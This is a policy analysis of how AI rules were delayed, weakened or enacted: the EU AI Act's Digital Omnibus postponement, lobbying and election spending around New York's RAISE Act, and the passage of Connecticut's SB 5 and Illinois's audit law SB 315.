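The European Union, like Colorado, postponed AI rules it had already enacted. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a lift, were due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, an amending regulation postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. The duties on makers of general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, stayed on schedule.

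### Who has to agree in Brussels

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then approve the same text. Approval in the Council usually requires 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the three institutions normally settle the text in closed meetings, called trilogues, before the final votes. The Commission can therefore block a change by not proposing it, and a majority in Parliament or a large enough minority of governments can block a proposed one.

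The AI Act also relies on bodies that have no vote on it. National authorities enforce most of the rules. Private standards organisations write harmonised standards, which turn broad duties, such as making a system accurate enough, into specific tests and procedures. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but regulators presume that a company following them complies with the matching part of the Act. If a standards body finishes its standards late, it can make the rules harder to apply, even though it can't repeal them.

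Delaying the high-risk rules required a new law, which had to get through the Commission, Parliament and Council. Defenders of the original date needed only one of the three to block it, the same advantage that opponents of new rules usually have. But all three backed the delay, largely because the standards and many national authorities weren't ready.

### A start date tied to standards

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a series of packages to simplify EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision that enough standards, guidelines or other support existed. The rules would have started six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI built into regulated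 products. Even without a decision, they would have started by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Parliament's committees rejected this trigger on 18 March 2026 because it left companies unsure when the rules would start. The vote was 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut*. The enacted law drops the trigger and keeps the latest start dates the Commission had offered, which gives companies certainty.

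Fixed dates also help supporters of the rules. With a trigger, companies whose staff help write the standards could have gained more delay, up to the final dates, if work on those standards had been slow.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
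| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

For some products, the delay could become a lasting exemption. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as under the original Act, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the old date, a hiring tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale. Now the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers update most AI software often, so many exemptions may be short,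 but that depends on how strictly regulators interpret "significant".

### Eight months from proposal to law

DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry's main European association, reports that EU laws in the 2019–2024 term took about 20 months to pass on average, while the AI Act took 39. The Omnibus took eight months. The Commission skipped a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

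The August deadline made the Omnibus resemble an American must-pass bill. If legislators failed to agree, the old dates would apply, so supporters of other measures could attach them to the delay. Spain proposed a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Belgium supported the aim but said it shouldn't slow the Omnibus down. The final Omnibus included the ban, which applies from 2 December 2026.

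Parliament and the Council also kept a safeguard that the Commission had proposed removing, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Companies must still list a system in a public EU database if they decide that it falls outside the high-risk rules, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task, though they will have to enter less information.

DIGITALEUROPE disliked the rush for the opposite reason. It hoped for deeper cuts than legislators could negotiate by August, so it wanted a separate law that only moved the dates, followed by slower talks on the rest of the Act. One cut it wanted was to take every regulated product out of the direct reach of most of the Act. The talks missed a late April target because of a dispute over products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional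 deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours. The deal made the change DIGITALEUROPE wanted only for machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

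### The rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus didn't move the dates for general-purpose models, so the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over their makers on schedule. It can demand information, test models and order changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

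The Omnibus gave makers of hiring software another 16 months to comply, but it also strengthened the AI Office, the regulator that frontier developers deal with most. The Office now oversees most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group makes both, with exceptions such as law enforcement and banking, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

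One likely reason for the different treatment is that, by November 2025, the model duties had already applied for more than three months and developers had a detailed guide to meeting them, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### Who refused the code of practice

Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they meet their duties while no harmonised standards for models exist. The AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part from September 2024 and commented on three drafts. The leading developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticised as privileged access.

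Early drafts of the code required makers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made that assessment optional but still required them to assess other risks, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The final code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the experts finished it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

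OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright provisions in particular. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

Developers could weaken the code during drafting, but refusing to sign it doesn't remove any of their duties under the Act. Meta, which refused, still has to show by its own methods that it complies, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office than a company that signed.

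### Who sits on the standards committee

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards on 22 May 2023, a year before the Act became law, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. CEN and CENELEC are two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards, due that August, would not be ready until 2026.

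National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, and outsiders can't look up who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. The European Commission, which had no official figures of its own, replied by citing a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants.

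Both descriptions could be accurate. A head count doesn't show who has time to write drafts and attend every meeting, and a large company can pay someone to do this full time. The EU gives the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work in all fields. They still have some influence on AI, since the small-business organisation chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

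The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The inquiry concerned openness and balance, and didn't examine whether companies had slowed the work.

### Why the standards were late

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has written about the committee's work, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, limited resources and the need for agreement among an unusually large and varied group. Existing international standards didn't cover everything in the Act. The Commission ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, as a shortcut because it treats risk differently from the Act. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

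The experts also had heated disputes about procedure and participation, according to Smith, with some worried about the August 2026 deadline and others about quality and consensus. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowed the committee to skip a final vote if national members supported a draft in an earlier consultation. Any comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

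Companies had a motive to slow the work once a delay to the Act seemed possible, but none of this shows that they did so deliberately. The ordinary problems of writing new standards with hundreds of people are enough to explain a missed deadline.

### Was compliance really impossible?

DIGITALEUROPE argued in February 2026 that companies couldn't realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. It expected only a few standards by the middle of the year and some not until 2027. It said companies usually need at least another twelve months to build standards into their products.

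Companies could have complied with the Act without the standards, which are voluntary. The duties are in the Act itself, so a company could have designed and documented its own tests for accuracy or bias. But a regulator might later have rejected its approach, and a small company would have found that risk harder to bear than Microsoft would. The missing authorities were a more basic problem, because some systems need outside certification and, without those authorities, nobody could approve the organisations that provide it.

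The institutions that approved the delay had helped make it necessary by missing their own deadlines. Governments were supposed to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but only a limited number had six months later, according to DIGITALEUROPE. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes the Chamber of Progress, an American industry group, asking for "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves.

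The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", official substitutes for missing standards that carry the same presumption of compliance. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write any and might issue guidance instead. Common specifications would have taken time too, but an early start could have made a shorter delay workable.

### The lobbying case

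Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl see the Omnibus mainly as a lobbying success. Their *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) estimates that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. These figures cover lobbying on all EU issues, not just the AI Act.

They then compare the Commission's proposal with what companies had requested. The trade group CCIA wanted a delay until at least twelve months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a delay until twelve months after the standards were available. Meta asked the EU to pause the whole Act, including enforcement.

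The proposal resembled the two associations' requests, but it gave stand-alone systems only six months and set final dates that didn't depend on standards. Meta didn't get the pause it had requested. The comparison starts from the changes the Commission proposed, so it is more likely to include requests that succeeded. It also can't separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of a problem that officials could see for themselves, since CEN and CENELEC had announced in April 2025 that they were behind schedule.

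The registration proposal is better evidence of industry influence. DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to abolish the database, and late standards were no reason to stop requiring companies to list systems they had exempted. The Commission proposed most of what industry wanted, but Parliament and the Council reversed the proposal.

Campaigners also say the companies have changed whom they lobby. Meta had met members of three right-wing and far-right groups in Parliament 38 times by January 2026, compared with one meeting with a far-right member in the whole previous term. Those groups could help form a majority in a close vote, but many of the 101 committee votes for fixed dates must have come from other groups.

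Late standards therefore seem to have caused some of the postponement, and also to have been a convenient reason for changes that had little to do with them. The same argument could come up again in 2027. If CEN and CENELEC publish the standards at the end of December 2026, and the Commission takes three months to review and endorse them, a twelve-month preparation period would end in late March 2028, almost four months after the stand-alone rules start. Companies don't need the full year because they can prepare from the drafts, but they could still ask for it.

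### Pressure from Washington

The US government opposed Europe's AI rules throughout 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the delay to a year-long campaign by the Trump administration and large technology companies.

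European companies had also campaigned for a delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk rules alone.

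Four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one close to Draghi's version. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to change course, particularly during tariff negotiations, but the public record doesn't show how much. Five days after the proposal, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was in Brussels asking for further changes to EU digital rules in return for lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

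Washington's objections do not seem to have determined what the EU postponed. The general-purpose model duties applied on time, even though they fall mostly on American developers and the April letter was about the code that supports them.

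## How do lobbying campaigns work across several venues, and what influence can be shown?

The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act came under pressure from three directions in the second week of December 2025. Governor Hochul proposed replacing their bill with California's weaker text. President Trump signed his order against state AI laws. And a super PAC backed by AI investors released its first advertisement against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress, as Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that week. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.)

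No public evidence shows that anyone planned the three together. Hochul had an end-of-year deadline, and Trump acted after Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. But pressure in one venue can help opponents in another. A sponsor who fears a federal override and an expensive election has more reason to accept a weak deal.

### How one venue affects another

A threat of federal preemption can discourage legislators from pursuing a state bill even if Congress never acts. Suppose a legislator values a law at 10 points if it lasts, and values the time and political favours needed to pass it at 6 points. The bill is worth pursuing. But if she thinks there is a 50% chance that the law will soon be overridden, its expected value falls to 5 points, and she should drop it.

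The White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia was publicly defiant for months. The bill didn't become law, but that alone doesn't show the pressure worked.

Lobbyists in Washington can also use state bills to argue that Congress should preempt state AI laws. CCIA, the technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, saying it would add to the fragmentation of state rules. Lamont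 signed the bill, which gave CCIA another example to use in Congress.

Once one state has a weak law, opponents can offer it as the model for the next. San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions added to the RAISE Act matched California's text by about 95%, a figure that covers only those provisions. A governor who copies another state's law can present the weakening of a bill as harmonisation, and companies already following the first law have little to object to. But a borrowed text doesn't have to be weaker, since Illinois used much the same model and added audits.

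Lawsuits can give legislators a reason to amend a law. In Colorado, sponsors said that replacing the 2024 law would make xAI's case moot, although a working group had agreed on most of the changes before xAI sued. Lobbyists can also warn of lawsuits before anyone files one. In March 2026, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". Nobody appears to have sued over a frontier law yet, so no lawsuit has led a state to soften one.

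### Who pays

Official filings disclose only some of the details of lobbying and political spending. Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their total spending and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill or what they asked for. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

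Two networks dominate AI spending on congressional elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants one national framework with light regulation. It has separate super PACs to support Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First, founded in response, wants stricter rules and has a similar structure. The FEC-based figures in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's trackers, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The networks' own totals and most of the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

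| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million together); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic (at least $20 million) |
| Election spending in FEC data | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending by its own count | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8.2 million against him | $15.0 million for him |
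| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The filings account for only a little over half of the $117 million the networks say they spent. The rest may include advertising about issues rather than candidates, which nonprofits often don't have to report to the FEC. Even reported spending can be hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*).

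Nearly all the money in Public First's two main super PACs came from other groups in the same network, chiefly its nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic disclosed a $20 million gift to that nonprofit. A spokesman told CNBC that the money was only for educating the public about AI policy (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). But such a gift can free other money for elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that, by September, Anthropic had given half of the nonprofit's $80 million, which would be about $40 million. Anthropic employees gave the super PACs another $3.2 million, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

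Meta has concentrated on state elections. It put $65 million into two committees to support industry-friendly candidates and counter state AI bills it considered burdensome, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Meta lists two more state committees on its website. One of them, Forge the Future Project, had received $2.8 million and spent half of it, according to 2025 records in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*.

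Meta's website also lists many of the trade groups it works with. Its memberships in 2025 included four groups active on AI regulation. CCIA opposed California's SB 53, commented on the Commerce Department's reporting rule and argues for preemption in Congress. NetChoice wrote to the FTC about preemption, Tech:NYC lobbied on the RAISE Act, and the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce helped rewrite that state's law. Meta says it doesn't always agree with these groups, and they have many other members, so their positions aren't necessarily Meta's. But membership lets a company support work in many venues without taking a public position in each.

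The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backs the American Innovators Network, which lobbies in the states. In 2025 the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York, according to state records described in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times.

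### Where developers disagree

OpenAI wants AI regulated only at the federal level, while Anthropic supports stricter rules and has backed state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Both companies say they are independent of the political groups. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to Leading the Future, whereas Anthropic's donation came from the company.

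The two sides are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final RAISE Act. Leading the Future supported it too. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a "comprehensive federal approach". Much of the dispute is therefore about how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

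xAI has mostly fought state laws in court, even though its owner, Elon Musk, supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic's critics suspect that the rules it favours would help its own business, according to Citation Needed. That could be true of a rule that also makes AI safer, so the motive doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one.

Employees don't always agree with their executives either. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI staff objected to its campaign against Bores, NDTV Profit reports.

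### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the race for an open congressional seat in Manhattan in October 2025, four months after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. By late November, Leading the Future had made him a target. It called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race.

The first advertisement said the bill would "crush innovation", cost New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also said groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, were backing Bores, a claim that Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety, and Bankman-Fried had funded some of the movement's groups before his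 arrest.

Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the RAISE Act and gave $500,000 to the super PAC Leading the Future, held a fundraiser for Governor Hochul while she was considering the bill. Supporters of the bill also held one for her. The fundraisers show that both sides had access to her, but not that either side bought her decision.

Leading the Future kept attacking Bores after Hochul had weakened the RAISE Act. According to CNBC, it supported the final law but opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger one. Influencing the bill therefore can't have been its only aim. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry group Chamber of Progress, as saying that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them not to promote regulation without the industry's input, and Public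 First promises to help those who do.

Supporters of Bores spent about twice as much as Leading the Future. Besides Public First's $15 million, he had help from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. City & State (2026), citing Politico, puts the total for Bores at around $18 million.

On 23 June 2026, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won the Democratic primary with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

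The margin was four points, so the attacks could have decided the race, but they could also have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores close to victory. Calvin is an interested party, and a candidate's support often grows during a campaign anyway. Measuring the effect of the attacks would require knowing how Bores would have done without them and without the money they attracted to his side.

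The result in that seat did little to help opponents of regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company.

It is less clear whether the campaign will deter other sponsors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against spending like Leading the Future's. Another sponsor might therefore expect help. But an ordinary state legislator can't count on $18 million in outside support, and may prefer to avoid a fight that would require it.

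### The midterm results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, while Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence that its spending worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. If each of the 48 had already had an 85% chance of winning, about 41 would have won even if the money had changed nothing. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks also largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. Many November results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of their spending.

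Public First helped elect two sponsors of major state AI laws to the House, California's Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel. They will be able to work on the federal bills that could preempt those laws. Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, putting $5.2 million behind the Republican, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump won by 18 points in 2024. A smaller pro-safety group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against two candidates, and both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

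A strong year for Democrats explains some of these results. AI was also unpopular, with two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expecting it to do society more harm than good. That unpopularity may matter more to a new member of Congress than a donation.

Even a winning candidate may not act as a donor hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another candidate it helped elect, has called for federal guardrails. Still, the network doesn't need a majority to block a bill, since AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election.

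### What interviews and hearings can show

Election spending is only one way to influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to benefit itself at the public's expense. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

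Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven mentioned its influence on the media.

These numbers count the experts who named each channel and don't measure how well it works. Seventeen people can't represent everyone in AI policy, and an expert may suspect influence without having seen it. The study is most useful as a list of channels to investigate, including some that wouldn't appear in campaign filings.

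*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looks for agenda-setting in six Senate hearings on "Oversight of AI" from 2023 and 2024. Leach coded 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies advance national values and need light regulation. She argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas and senators adopted them, which made stricter options seem unrealistic.

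The quotations show that executives and senators often talked about AI in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence that the senators picked up this language from the executives. For example, Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third.

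She also writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but she counts 21 witnesses in her methods section, which would put the industry's share just under half. The ten seem to include Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as both an academic and an industry representative. He had signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful models.

The study also doesn't trace what senators did next. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he didn't expect a pause in AI development. But in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of the most advanced models, which is far from light regulation. Congress never enacted the proposal, but the hearings alone can't show whether industry influence was the reason.

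### Why timing isn't proof

When legislators make a change that a company asked for, the company may have caused it, but the legislators may also have wanted it already or been persuaded by another group. Lobbyists tend to concentrate on bills that are likely to change, so lobbying and amendments would often occur together even if lobbying had no effect. Tran and colleagues cite a related warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching a group's preferences doesn't by itself establish capture.

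Lobbying can influence a bill even when no change is visible. Bores gave the leading AI companies an early draft of the RAISE Act in 2024, and a second one before he introduced the bill. Some replied with what he called "very substantive engagement". If he changed the bill in response, a comparison that starts with the introduced version would not show those changes.

Dated drafts can show whether a provision changed before or after a company objected to it. Letters and marked-up drafts are better evidence, since they can show who asked for what and why an official agreed. Legislators received 73 letters in favour of the RAISE Act and six against, according to the San Francisco Public Press, so the volume of opposing letters is unlikely to explain Hochul's changes. But the count doesn't show what her office heard in private, and that correspondence matters most.

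Comparing texts can show where a law's wording came from. If an unusual phrase appears first in a company's proposal and later in a law, copying is likely. But Hochul's amendment took its wording from a California law that anyone could read, so the match doesn't show who persuaded her to use it.

A fair test would also count the requests that officials refused, such as CCIA's request for a veto in Connecticut. The RAISE Act alone might suggest that technology groups usually get what they want from governors.

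## What has helped AI rules pass and stay in force?

Governor Ned Lamont rejected the industry's veto requests and signed Connecticut's SB 5 in late May 2026. About six weeks later, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. Each bill had support from parties that might have been expected to oppose it, namely Lamont in Connecticut and two of the largest developers in Illinois.

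### An audit law that OpenAI and Anthropic supported

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, the trade group that had also opposed California's SB 53, objected to the bill's audits, telling a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which made it harder for TechNet to argue that it was unworkable for developers.

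OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could help by "advancing aligned frameworks". Illinois legislators largely modelled their bill on the California and New York laws (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the bill required little of large developers that they didn't already have to do elsewhere.

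The audit's limits made it easier for developers to accept, whether or not the sponsors meant them as concessions. It starts in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release a risky model.

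*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois Governor Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI safety laws. He used the signing ceremony to criticise Trump and Congress for not passing a similar law.

### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont had long worried that AI regulation would hurt business. The state Senate passed earlier bills by Senator James Maroney, a fellow Democrat, in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House after Lamont threatened to veto them.

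Maroney's 2025 bill would have created a single framework for high-risk AI, while his 2026 bill, SB 5, combines narrower rules on subjects such as chatbots and hiring software, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Employers must tell people when they use certain hiring software, but they don't have to assess its risks. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that the law also avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination". That concept had been central to the fight in Colorado.

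He also added parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, one on children's use of social media and chatbots and one on a "regulatory sandbox" where companies can test products under state supervision. A veto would therefore have blocked the governor's own proposals. CT Mirror (2026) reports that this agreement persuaded House leaders to allow a vote on the bill, which they had refused to do in 2025. It passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17. Several House Republicans said the changes had met their concerns about small businesses.

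Lamont said he also changed his mind because the federal government and social media companies were doing too little, according to WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026).

In March, NetChoice (2026) urged legislators to pass only the bill's educational provisions. On 6 May, it asked Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that the bill compelled speech and added to the patchwork of state laws. Lamont's spokesperson had already said that he would sign it.

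The compromise requires little of frontier developers. They may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and the larger ones must set up an anonymous reporting channel. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Legislation* (2026), compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A $1,000 fine is 0.0002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

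SB 5's rules for companion chatbots are much tougher. DLA Piper (2026) thinks they may be the most restrictive in the country. They resemble those in a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025.

### Dates that don't wait

Legislators can also protect a rule through the way they write it, but this usually means leaving something out or making the rule harder to update.

The Illinois and Connecticut laws set calendar dates for their duties, so legislators would have to pass another bill to delay them. When a duty depends on an agency's rules, the agency can cause a delay without a vote. In June 2026, for example, the Illinois Department of Human Rights postponed a hearing on its proposed rules for telling workers about AI in employment decisions without announcing a new date (Faegre Drinker, 2026). European legislators avoided a similar problem by refusing to tie the AI Act's high-risk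 rules to the completion of standards.

The disadvantage of a fixed date is that it may arrive before anyone is ready. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the standards and oversight bodies auditors need are still at an early stage. They warn that requiring audits without well-designed institutions could let the industry capture its auditors. By contrast, California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve independent evaluators but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

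Legislators can still move a fixed date, as they did in Colorado and the EU.

### Writing for a judge

A disclosure rule is easier to defend under the First Amendment if it asks companies for facts about their own products. For example, Connecticut's notice about hiring software requires an employer to state the software's name and purpose, what kinds of personal data it uses, and where the data comes from. NetChoice's objection shows that such a law can still attract a compelled-speech claim, but the state would have a good answer.

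However, an applicant won't learn from the notice whether the software is biased. Frontier laws involve a similar trade-off. The public learns more from a developer's judgements about risk than from plain facts, but a requirement to disclose those judgements is harder to defend.

Legislators can include findings in a law, which are statements about the problem and why the state needs to act. California's SB 53 begins with several, some of which refer to the expert group Governor Newsom had appointed. Findings help a state show what interest a law serves, but they don't bind judges. In *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Supreme Court said that deference to a legislative finding can't limit a court's inquiry when First Amendment rights are at stake.

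Careless legislative findings can help a law's challengers. Vermont restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records in drug marketing, and its legislature found that such marketing often conflicted with the state's goals. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down, citing the findings as evidence that Vermont was targeting speech it disliked.

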